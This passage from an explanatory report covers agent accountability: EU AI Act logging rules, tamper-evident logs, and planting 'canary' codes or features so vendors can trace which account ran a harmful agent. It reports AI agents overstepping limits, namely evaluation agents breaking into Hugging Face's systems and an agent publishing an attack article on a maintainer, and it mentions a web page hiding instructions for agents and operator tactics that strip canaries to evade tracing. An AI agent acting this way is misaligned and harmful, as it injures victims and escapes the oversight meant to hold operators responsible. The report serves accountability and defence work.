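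An accusation based on this method would therefore be wrong about three times out of four, far too often to hold anyone responsible. The method could help investigators decide whose records to request first, but it works only if every agent's provider has agreed to mark its text. Nian and colleagues did not test it against people who try to remove or forge marks, and they note that heavy rewriting gradually erases them. Even a perfectly marked message from the second agent would not show whether the shop owner had approved the orders.

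### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU will require logs for *high-risk* AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include systems that sort job applications, score exams or decide who can get a loan. An agent that buys jars is not on the list, but the logging requirement would probably apply if the shop owner used an agent to shortlist applicants for a sales job.

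The AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses the system professionally. For an agent, this is usually the operator. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

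None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for recruitment and other listed uses on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for those uses and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

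The law specifies little about what a log should contain. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not mention the operator, the delegating agent or approvals. A recruitment agent's log might therefore comply without showing which employee started the agent.

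Technical standards could fill this gap, and delays in writing them were one reason for the postponement. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, and it covers quality management. For now, a company that wants to trace its agents' actions will have to choose for itself which fields to log.

Six months may also be too short. If a rejected applicant learns after eight months that an agent misread her application, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the evidence. The duty to keep logs covers only logs under a company's control, so an employer whose agent runs entirely on a provider's servers should make sure its contract entitles it to copies.

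### Storage, trade secrets and personal data

A more detailed log is more useful to an investigator, but it can do more damage if the wrong person obtains it. Storage is easier to manage than this risk. The sample log needs about 200 bytes per entry, or 0.6 megabytes for 3,000 orders. If the software instead stored the full input of every model call, at 100,000 tokens (roughly 400 kilobytes) each, 3,000 calls would take up 1.2 gigabytes.

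Most of that would be repetition, because an agent's software often resends the conversation so far with every call. The cyber agencies say agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which also makes them hard to search, and recommend storage-efficient methods. A provider can save most of the space without losing any evidence by storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards.

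The log's contents are more sensitive. Purchaser Ltd's log may include its confidential instructions to the agent, the prices that suppliers offered the shop owner, and emails from her customers. If the agent works for an employee, the log is also a detailed record of that person's working day. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive logs can conflict with the European data protection principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and restricted access, but have not established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

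**Redaction.** Passwords, access keys and full card numbers should never enter the log, since an investigator hardly ever needs them and a thief could use them. But if Purchaser Ltd blacked out the buyers' names in the jar orders, nobody could see that the agent had used 3,000 different ones. The software could instead replace each name with its own code, used every time the name appears, and keep the list of names separately. The code could be a hash that depends on both the name and a secret key. Without the key, anyone could hash a list of common names and look for matches.

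**Access rules.** The glass supplier needs the entries about its own orders, but not the prices its competitors offered. It could receive an extract, which an independent auditor could check against the full log to confirm that nothing relevant is missing. The system should also record who has looked at the log and why, so that an employee who reads a customer's emails out of curiosity leaves a trace.

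**Deletion dates.** Some parts of a log can be kept longer than others. For example, Purchaser Ltd might delete saved web pages and model inputs after six months but keep the short entries for three years in case of a legal claim. After six months, an investigator could still see that the shop owner had approved only 200 jars, but could no longer read the page that may have misled the agent. If the log retains a hash of the page and the comparison site still has a copy, the investigator can check whether the copy matches the hash. A complaint should suspend deletion of all records connected with it, so Purchaser Ltd and the second provider need to hear about the 3,000 orders before the six months are over.

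## Protecting logs against alteration

By the time anyone complains about the orders for 3,000 jars, the second agent's provider has a reason to change its log. If an employee deletes the entry for the price comparison site and changes the number of jars in the agent's recorded task from 200 to 3,000, the shop owner appears to have asked for all of them. Purchaser Ltd's log would contradict this, but an investigator could not tell which company had altered its records.

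A log is hardest to protect from the company or person who keeps it, because they have had full access from the beginning, often including the keys that are supposed to protect the log. An outside intruder may also want to change a log to hide a break-in, but can start only after getting in. An agent is easier to keep out, because a company can deny it permission to write to the log.

### From an ordinary file to a signed log

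Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any protection that would reveal a change to the log.

If a log is kept in an ordinary file or database table with no protection, anyone with administrator rights can change "3,000" to "200" without leaving a trace. *Append-only* storage lets users add entries but not delete or reorder old ones. This prevents accidents and stops tampering by an agent with few permissions, but everyone has to trust the storage to work correctly. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes this objection to "write only" devices. The owner could also copy the log to a new device and leave out embarrassing entries.

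A *hash chain* lets others check the entries themselves. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means that the software joins the two before hashing them. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. The software must write an entry in exactly the same form every time, because even an extra space would change the hash.

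The table shows three entries from the second provider's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:58:40, open price comparison site | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 01:59:30, order 3,000 jars, refused | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | 02:00:05, order 1 jar for "A. Miller", accepted | b409 | e25d |

If an employee changes "3,000 jars" in entry 2 to "200 jars", an auditor who recalculates the hash of that entry gets 51fa instead of the b409 stored in the log, so the check fails. If the employee also replaces b409 with 51fa, entry 2 passes, but the auditor then uses 51fa to recalculate the hash of entry 3 and gets 9d33 instead of e25d. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

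A *signed* log is harder for an intruder to alter undetected, because the intruder can recalculate the hashes but can't sign them without the private key. Outsiders can check the signatures without relying on the company's systems, and the company can't easily deny that the log is its own. But a company that holds the key can alter its log and sign it again. The top level on Nian and colleagues' scale therefore protects a log much better against intruders than against its owner.

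In AGTP-LOG, a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the platform that operates the log signs each entry, so an agent can't forge its own record, but the platform still could. Nian and colleagues also point out that signing an old log does not show that nobody changed it earlier. If the second provider signs its log only after hearing of the complaint, the signature proves very little.

### What a hash chain does not reveal

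Recalculating a hash chain takes little time. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a design that builds checks on agents' tool calls into an operating system, and reports that adding an entry to its hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, the second provider could recalculate the hashes for all 3,000 orders in about two milliseconds.

The provider could also delete the end of the log, such as the last 2,800 orders, and all the remaining hashes would still match. Cryptographers call this a *truncation attack*, but entries can also be lost from the end by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a program that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and records each decision in a hash chain. Shaw set the database to confirm new entries before it had saved them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that the program had already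 sent out disappeared from the log, yet every chain passed its check. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the log with the clients' own records.

A company can also keep two versions of its log and show each to different people. The second provider might give Purchaser Ltd one version and the glass supplier another, each with a consistent chain.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured some of these gaps by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten places. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. It revealed none of the ten cases in which the log split into two versions. Even the changes it revealed would have passed the check if the attacker had recalculated the later hashes.

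### Replacing and erasing keys

In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect old entries from an intruder. The logging software protects each entry with a secret key. After every entry, it replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

new key = hash(old key)

Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot work out the earlier ones. A trusted outsider keeps a copy of the first key and can check the entries by calculating all the later keys from it.

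Suppose the second provider's software works this way and an intruder breaks in at 9:00 on Tuesday. He can forge new entries with the key he finds, but the entries from 2:00 depend on keys that no longer exist on that computer, so he can delete them but can't replace them with convincing false ones. Cryptographers call this property *forward integrity*. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their own system also can't make new entries trustworthy once an intruder controls the computer that writes them.

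This method does little against a dishonest provider, which could secretly keep the old keys instead of erasing them.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

A copy of the latest hash must be kept where the log's owner can't change it. The hash is only 32 bytes long, but it depends on every entry so far. If the second provider regularly sends it to an outsider, who doesn't need to see the log, an auditor can later check whether the log still produces the same hashes.

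The provider can still rewrite anything it has added since it last sent a hash. The second agent placed an order every five seconds until 6:10. If the provider sent a hash every hour on the hour and decided at 6:30 to alter its log, it could hide only the last 120 orders. If it sent one every midnight, it could hide all 3,000.

The outsider might be an auditor, a timestamping service that signs each hash together with the time, or a public log like the one for website certificates. Agent Flight Recorder publishes its hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Using these hashes, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected all ten split logs as well as every edit and deletion.

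They estimate that protecting 100,000 log entries by publishing a hash after every 100 would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain itself and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At these rates, protecting the 3,000 orders would cost about $207 on Ethereum itself or 7 cents on the other network. The estimates combine measurements from a test network with assumed prices, and actual prices fluctuate.

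Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral body. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. The glass supplier and the second provider had never dealt with each other, so they had not agreed on a neutral body. A court would probably still accept an established timestamping service that the supplier had no part in choosing, so many disputes like theirs may not need a blockchain.

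With any of these methods, somebody has to notice if the hashes stop arriving, because a dishonest company might delay sending one until it has finished editing the log. A lodged hash also can't restore a lost log. It proves only that the log existed, although a company that can't produce the log will have to explain why.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Suppose the supplier wants to check that one of its orders is in the log that produced a lodged hash. With a simple chain, it would need all the later entries, including those about other shops, to recalculate every hash from that order onwards.

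A *Merkle tree* avoids this. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the *tree head*, remains. The company deposits the tree head with the outsider.

In a log of four entries, the supplier can check entry 3 with just two hashes from the provider: the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The supplier hashes its own copy of entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, and then combines that with the hash of entries 1 and 2. The final hash should match the lodged tree head, but it would differ if the provider had changed entry 3.

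Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of n entries contains about log₂(n) hashes. A million entries require 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and two million require 21.

Crosby and Wallach use such a tree for logs whose keeper isn't trusted. Auditors can ask the keeper to prove that an entry is still in the log and that the current log contains an earlier version unchanged. The size of both proofs grows logarithmically with the number of entries. In their benchmarks, the software handled more than 1,750 new entries and more than 8,000 audits per second. However, the proofs protect the log only if somebody requests them.

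A tree also makes it easier to keep the rest of the log confidential. Agent Flight Recorder puts only a hash of each action's details into the tree and encrypts the details separately, with a different key for each entry. The second provider could therefore give the supplier only the keys to the supplier's own orders.

Separate storage would also let the provider delete a saved web page after six months without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only the page's hash. If the page itself were part of the chained entry, deleting it would make the check fail, just as tampering does.

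### Measured costs

The published figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000, mainly because they measure different things.

| System | Measured cost | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | 0.73 microseconds per entry | The hash chain step alone |
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds per entry (median), against 20 for a plain text log | Structured entries, hash chain, Merkle tree and signing |
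| Aegis, by Nian and colleagues | 8.3 milliseconds per tool call (median) | Checking the call against rules as well as recording it |
| Oathpost, by Shaw | About 45% of the server's time per decision | Saving the entry to disk before the agent gets an answer |

Hashing accounts for very little of the overhead. Agent Flight Recorder also needs 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 for the plain log. Its slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds, because the software builds a tree and signs its head after every hundredth entry. These delays matter little for an agent whose model takes at least a second to respond.

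Saving each entry safely to disk can be a bigger constraint. Each decision had to wait for the previous entry in that customer's chain, so on a laptop Oathpost could handle about 58 decisions per second for one customer before delays became too long. That rate is far more than the second agent needed, but a customer with thousands of busy agents might need several chains.

While these systems record what agents do, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, apply a hash chain to the model's history, including its training, tests, approvals and release. Their open-source software could help show which version of a model the second agent was using that night and who had approved it. They write that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Shaw's experiment shows that an auditor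 cannot rely on this check to detect truncation unless the company also stores hashes elsewhere, which Ojewale and colleagues suggest as an option.

### The IETF drafts

There is no agreed standard for protecting agents' logs yet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with a SHA-256 hash chain and optional signatures. For agents with verified identities, a separate component should write the log and sign it with its own key. When a session ends, the software calculates a hash of the whole session, and the company should store that hash in a separate system.

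The format deliberately records only hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs. This protects personal data, but nobody could tell from the log that the second agent had tried to order 3,000 jars. The investigator would need the original order from another system and could then check it against the hash.

If a person demands that an entry be deleted, Sharif would replace it with a *tombstone*, which records the deletion, the reason for it and the original hash. The software can then accept the break in the chain. But a dishonest company could delete an awkward entry and claim it was responding to a privacy request, so an auditor should ask to see the request.

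Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, which the IETF has not endorsed. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Shaw reports that a later revision adds signed statements that the log is complete. The IETF working group *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, which was still only proposed when Shaw described it in November, aims to create common records that work across companies.

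### What an unaltered log does not prove

All these methods show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. If the second provider's software recorded "approved by operator" for an order the shop owner had never seen, the chain would preserve the false approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that an approval carry the approver's own signature, tied to the specific action. If the shop owner's phone had signed an approval for 200 jars, the provider could not turn it into an approval for 3,000.

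The times in a log may also be false. A hash lodged with an outsider proves that an entry existed by the time the outsider received the hash, but the provider could have written the entry at 5:50 and dated it 2:00. Sharif suggests comparing the log's times with those in other companies' systems.

An unaltered log can still be incomplete, because actions that bypass the logging software never enter it. Agent Flight Recorder does not guarantee that it records every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that hardware attestation could one day prove to outsiders that the unmodified logging software was running, which would make the software harder to bypass.

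Oathpost reduces the problem by saving each decision before sending it. If an agent has to wait for permission and every action goes through Oathpost, a crash can't leave an action without a record. In 70 runs with faults such as crashes, broken connections and full storage, Shaw found that the log contained every decision Oathpost had sent.

This caution produces the opposite error, in which the log records a decision that the agent may never have acted on. Out of about 156,000 requests, 287 got no answer even though the program had recorded a decision, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second deadline. An agent that had stopped waiting would not have acted on these decisions, so an investigator can't treat "allowed" in the log as proof that the agent acted.

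### Receipts from the other side

The parties an agent deals with can supply some of what its log leaves out. Suppose the agent signs every order, and the supplier's web shop returns a signed receipt with the time and a hash of the order. Each side then holds a record signed by the other, which it couldn't have forged itself. The supplier could produce the signed originals if the second provider deleted 2,800 orders from its log, but it would have no signatures for any orders it invented to claim more money.

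Shaw found the seven lost decisions by a similar comparison. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for working out who is responsible when several agents cause harm, also flags a message as missing if it has a receipt but no log entry. Another draft submitted to the IETF defines signed receipts that anyone can check without contacting the issuer. These receipts cover decisions about agents' tool calls.

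The exchange could also provide an outsider to hold the log's hashes. If every order included the latest hash of the second provider's log, the supplier would collect 3,000 hashes with almost no extra work. The provider could then change almost nothing recorded before the last order without contradicting a hash it had signed.

Signed receipts work only if both sides take part and don't collude. A shop has a reason to issue them because it wants to be paid. A price comparison site has no such reason, and if it hid instructions for agents in its page, it is unlikely to want to sign a copy of that page. Someone whose computer an agent breaks into receives no signed order and has to start with whatever traces the agent left behind.

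## Tracing a harmful act back to an account

A victim's records show what an agent did, but only the model vendor's logs show which account was behind it. To trace the act, somebody has to search those logs for the session that produced it.

A complaint gives the vendor little to search for. The glass supplier can report 3,000 false orders between 2:00 and 6:10 on Tuesday morning, but thousands of the vendor's customers may have had agents buying things at that time. The supplier also doesn't know which vendor to ask.

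Tracing by hand is too slow to repeat for every incident. Chocron and colleagues compare the problem to handling software vulnerability reports. NIST processed 45% more of these reports in 2025 than in any earlier year, but its backlog grew.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, shows that a victim can know in detail what an attacker did without knowing who was responsible. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, used AI to reconstruct the sequence within hours, and knew which credentials the agents had touched. But it could not identify the operator or the model, or tell whether the model was hosted by a vendor or ran on the attacker's own hardware. It had reported the intrusion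 to the police.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two investigations met.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Discloses the intrusion without naming anyone | Has not connected the intrusion with its own agents |
| July 17 | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | Still does not know who was responsible | Receives an alert about odd behaviour in its own systems, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
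| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials, and reports an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account in its own findings | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left in an outside storage account, and contacts Hugging Face; after comparing findings, tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| July 21 | Comments on the incident in OpenAI's announcement | Announces publicly that its models were responsible |

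OpenAI took the matching credentials as a sign that the companies might be investigating the same incident, but they weren't proof, because two intruders can steal the same password. The matching hostname (the name of a particular server) and storage account made a coincidence much less likely. This agreement between two sets of records is also better evidence than either company's public statement. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised scepticism about OpenAI's first account because such disclosures also advertise how capable a company's models are.

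Even if OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face or the police might have traced the agents to OpenAI through the hostname. The storage account would have misled them at first, because it belonged to an uninvolved user of another company, whose credentials the agents had found exposed on the internet. Even with the hostname, investigators would have needed OpenAI's internal logs to tell whether OpenAI was running the agents or an intruder had taken over one of its servers. Getting those logs from an unwilling company could have taken months.

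OpenAI also had to notice the problem before it could come forward. The Decoder reported that the company took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were behind the hack. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An operator with less monitoring might never have noticed, and a criminal operator would not have contacted the victim.

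Hugging Face's own analysis of its log also mattered. The hosted models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis. A smaller victim, such as the glass supplier, might not have been able to do the analysis.

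### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh had far less information in early 2026, when the agent MJ Rathbun published its article about him. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he called the agent untraceable. He collected its public activity on GitHub, the platform where it submitted code, and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the article eight hours in. The pattern suggests that software was doing the work, but it doesn't help identify who started the software.

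Shambaugh then asked people who ran agents built with OpenClaw, the same open-source software, to check whether this one was theirs. To keep out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good test of who controls an account, and an operator can pass it without giving a name.

The operator who came forward remained anonymous, and nobody has publicly linked the agent to a legal name. Shambaugh found a few clues to the person's location and demographic group but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He also could not verify the operator's story. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the article on its own, 20% that the operator had directed the attack and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an agent.

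GitHub and the model vendors probably had records that could have taken the search further. The operator switched between vendors, but a trace might still have been possible because it does not require a complete record of the agent's activity. If Shambaugh's message rejecting the code had contained a distinctive phrase, that phrase would probably have been in the logs of whichever vendor's model processed the message.

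### Planting a signal in what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. A *canary* is a distinctive signal that somebody places in content an agent will read, so that the vendor can later search its logs for that signal. The stolen credentials in the Hugging Face case worked rather like accidental canaries, because they were unusual strings that both companies could recognise.

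Suppose the second agent returns to the glass supplier's web shop on Wednesday night. The supplier has reported Tuesday's orders to a police unit, which has an arrangement with the main model vendors. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Inject.** The police unit works out what the agent will read. At its request, the web shop adds a random code, such as "K7P2-QR4M", to the confirmation page for the agent's next order.
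2. **Request.** The shop's server records that the agent opened the page at 02:00:05. The police unit sends the code to each vendor and asks for a search of the sessions active between 01:59 and 02:01. The extra time allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. **Search.** Each vendor looks for the code in the inputs of those sessions. It searches within its own systems, so the police unit does not see other customers' sessions.
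4. **Return.** A vendor that finds a match identifies the session and the account. It can warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend the account, and it can give the police the customer's details if the law allows.

In this case, the account would probably belong to the second agent's provider. Investigators would then need records from both that provider and Purchaser Ltd to trace the act to the shop owner.

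The search takes less computation than it may seem, because the amount depends on how many sessions were active in those two minutes, not on the size of the vendor's archive. Chocron and colleagues also found that searching the text as tokens was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter.

Placing the code is easy if the victim can still reach the agent, for example through a web shop, a chat or a phone call. If the agent chooses whom to contact, the police have to guess where it will go next. This is fairly easy if the agent is working through a company's staff list in alphabetical order, but not if it picks victims at random. According to Chocron and colleagues, a wrong guess means only that the agent never reads the code. If the police put the code on a public page, however, each visitor should get a different one, because otherwise every agent that reads the page will match.

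The supplier may not have to wait for the agent to return, because any long enough piece of text can serve as a canary if no other session contained it at the time. If the shop already puts a random eight-character code on every confirmation page, Tuesday's 3,000 pages contain 3,000 possible canaries. With 36 possible letters and digits, there are about 2.8 trillion such codes, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely. Any shop that accepts orders from agents could easily take this precaution, although it helps only while the vendor still has the logs.

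### Exact codes and careless operators

Exact codes work very well when the operator isn't trying to hide. In the experiments by Chocron and colleagues, the search found every code that reached the model, both in conversations and in responses from web servers.

Getting the code to the model is harder. An agent's software often strips a web page down to its main text, and a phone agent may mishear a code read aloud. Even when an AI model extracted the content of web pages, the best-placed visible codes survived more than 60% of the time. In another test, a filter in front of the agent removed anything resembling a tracking code. Codes in file names still reached the model 90% of the time, compared with 24% for codes in a page's hidden description tags. A shop should therefore put the code in something the agent needs, such as the order number or a download link.

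Filtering also made the agent less useful. The test agent solved 46% of its hacking exercises without a filter, 27% with the general filter and 9% with one that looked for canaries. However, an operator could use a less crude method, such as software that paraphrases every page before the model reads it, which can remove an exact code while keeping the meaning. Exact codes are therefore suited to tracing careless operators and hijacked agents, but not a determined fraudster.

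### Signals in the meaning

Chocron and colleagues put the signal in the meaning, style or structure of the content to counter an operator who rewrites incoming text. In a support chat, for example, the police might write as a hesitant employee who gives prices as ranges, mentions a delayed delivery, asks for every answer twice and compares each product with a cheaper one. Many chats contain one of these features, but few contain most of them. The features should also be useful to the agent, so that an operator who removes them makes the agent worse at its task.

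The police start with a list of *n* possible features, secretly choose *k* of them at random and work them into what the agent reads. The vendor uses a trained classifier to estimate which features each session contains. A session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of the *k* chosen features. If *n* = 30 and *k* = 5, there are 142,506 possible combinations, so an operator who has the full list still doesn't know which five features to remove.

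The researchers tested this on 200,000 artificial conversations, a large collection of real web pages, and sessions in which an agent tried to solve 15 hacking exercises. They then repeated the tests with software that rewrote the marked content before the agent's model received it. The simpler version rephrased everything. The informed version had the list of possible features, but not the secret choice, and replaced every feature it recognised. The table gives the results for *k* = 5.

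| Setting | Features required | Found without rewriting | Found after general rephrasing | Found after informed rewriting | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages resisted rewriting best because they express the same feature in many places. A local business's site, for instance, shows what it is in its menu, headings and text, and a rewriter that changes one may miss the others. In the conversations, each feature appeared in a single message, so an informed rewriter could remove it much more easily.

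The figures for hacking exercises are less precise than they look because the samples are small. The 96.4% represents 27 of 28 sessions, and the false matches come from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones. Longer texts give the classifier more chances to find a feature, so length may account for part of the recovery rate. The conversation figures rest on about 180,000 unmarked examples, but an AI model wrote all of them, and real customers may write differently.

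Informed rewriting has drawbacks for the operator. With nine features per conversation, it made messages more than twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent that loses a quarter of the numbers its victims send will make mistakes. In one set of runs of the hacking exercises, informed rewriting cut the share of solved tasks from 39% to 17%. These tests used more than five features, so they don't show exactly how large the drawbacks are for the evasion in the table.

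An operator who also knows *k* and *m* could prevent a match by dropping every conversation that contains *m* or more features from the whole list. But ordinary conversations contain such features too, so with nine features chosen and six required, he would have to drop 84% of unmarked conversations. That would ruin most scams, although an operator who needs only a few victims might accept it.

Raising *m* reduces false matches but makes evasion easier. Suppose an operator reliably removes 15 of the 30 features from everything his agent reads. If a match requires three of the five chosen features, he has a 50% chance of escaping, because he escapes whenever he removes at least three of the five. If a match requires four, removing two is enough, and his chance of escaping rises to about 84%.

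### Three hundred innocent sessions

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low, but a vendor searches many sessions at once. Suppose 20,000 conversations are active in the search window and one of them belongs to the fraudster. The expected number of innocent matches is

20,000 × 0.015 = 300.

The search also has a 96.4% chance of finding the fraudster's conversation. A vendor that picked one of the roughly 301 matches at random would have about a 0.3% chance of picking the right one. Suspending all the matching accounts would stop the fraudster but also interrupt about 300 innocent customers.

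The police can repeat the test with newly chosen features and count only sessions that match both times. If the tests are independent, the results are

- innocent matches: 20,000 × 0.015 × 0.015 = 4.5, or about 5
- chance of finding the fraudster: 0.964 × 0.964 ≈ 93%.

Five sessions are few enough for a trained employee to check by hand.

*Independent* means that an innocent session which matched the first time is no more likely than any other to match the second time. That assumption may well be false. A worried customer who repeats questions will probably keep doing so, and a long conversation has more chances to match in both tests. If 20% of the 300 innocent sessions matched again, 60 would remain instead of about 5. The police can reduce this overlap by choosing different kinds of features for the second test, and a vendor should measure it on ordinary traffic before relying on the calculation.

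The recovery figure depends on a similar assumption about the fraudster's session, and on him not rewriting what his agent reads. If he uses informed rewriting, each test finds him only 19.2% of the time, and both tests find him less than 4% of the time. Using more features per test helps. With nine features and a threshold of four, the search found 99.4% of unaltered conversations and 47% of those altered by an informed rewriter.

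Another option is a single stricter test that requires six of nine features. This cut false matches to 0.2%, or 40 of the 20,000 sessions, but found only 79% of marked conversations even without rewriting. Two independent tests would produce fewer false matches and find more marked conversations, but the agent would have to come back or stay in contact long enough for a second test.

The number of false matches also grows with the number of vendors. If the police ask five vendors with 20,000 active conversations each, a single test produces about 1,500 false matches. At the four vendors the fraudster isn't using, every match is false, so a vendor can't assume that its highest-scoring session is the fraudster's. Narrowing the time window is often the easiest remedy. A window with only 2,000 active conversations per vendor would produce 30 false matches at each instead of 300.

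Even a correct match proves only that the session received the marked content. A fraudster who suspects a canary could forward the page to other people, whose agents would also read it. Before acting, the vendor should check whether the session also did what the victim reported. In the jar case, it could look for an instruction to place an order at 02:00. An action log like the one described earlier would make this check much easier.

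### Who may request a search

A canary can identify anyone whose agent reads a certain text, whether or not that person has done anything wrong. A government could put codes on pages about a banned political party and ask vendors which users' agents had visited them. A company could try to unmask an anonymous critic, or find out which of its customers were also researching a competitor. Vendors should therefore require evidence of a specific harm before they search for a code.

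Chocron and colleagues would let police forces, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and similar accountable organisations make requests on behalf of victims. Vendors would authenticate each request, limit how many an organisation can make and record them for audit. This is a sensible starting point, but these organisations don't all need the same answer. A possible division looks like this:

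| Who asks | What it may request | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Nothing directly, but it can report the harm to an authorised organisation | Whether somebody has dealt with the agent |
| A platform or web host | A search for an exact code from its own service | Whether the vendor found and stopped the session |
| Police with a court's approval | A search for an exact code or for features | Account details, after a review of the matches |

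With this division, the supplier's web host could get the agent stopped quickly without learning the operator's name. The supplier would still need a legal way to get the name if it wanted compensation.

US police have already asked an AI company to identify a person from their prompts. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known federal search warrant that asked OpenAI for user data. Investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several child-abuse websites. According to Gizmodo, they knew to ask OpenAI because the suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. Stanford CIS (2026), a law centre, notes that the government used the Stored Communications Act, and treats this as a concession that the government needs a warrant for such data.

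A canary search requires the vendor to look through many innocent customers' sessions to find one suspect. The US Supreme Court considered a similar search in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to provide data on phones within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. As NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, the court held on June 29, 2026 that obtaining a person's location data this way is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The court did not decide whether this warrant was specific enough and had sufficient grounds.

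NC Criminal Law says the ruling may also affect other searches of large databases for an unknown suspect, such as warrants to identify everyone who typed certain search terms. Courts might treat canary searches similarly. A search for a random code that only one visitor received should be easier to defend than a search for common features that returns 300 people. The police can explain in advance why the code should lead to one session, whereas most of the 300 people are certain to be innocent.

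In *Chatrie*, Google gave the police data in steps, each with more detail about fewer people. Justice Jackson objected that no judge had supervised these steps, which left too much to Google and the police. A warrant for a canary search could avoid this by fixing the time window, the features and the threshold beforehand, and by requiring the police to return to the judge with the number of matches before they received any names. That would be slow, but the vendor could pause an agent that was still causing harm in the meantime.

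The court's decision came after Google had moved its users' location histories from its servers to their own devices, so investigators can't get them by serving a warrant on Google. Model vendors could also stop storing what their customers send. That would protect privacy but make canary searches impossible. If vendors keep inputs only briefly, an authorised organisation should be able to ask them to preserve the sessions from a specific two-minute period while a judge considers the request.

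Finally, somebody has to check that the vendor searches honestly. Chocron and colleagues assume that it does, but in the Hugging Face case the vendor was also the operator. A search limited to paying customers' accounts would have missed OpenAI's evaluation. Vendors should therefore include their own research and testing in every search, and an outside auditor should occasionally plant test canaries to check whether vendors find them.

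### Protecting people whose sessions match by accident
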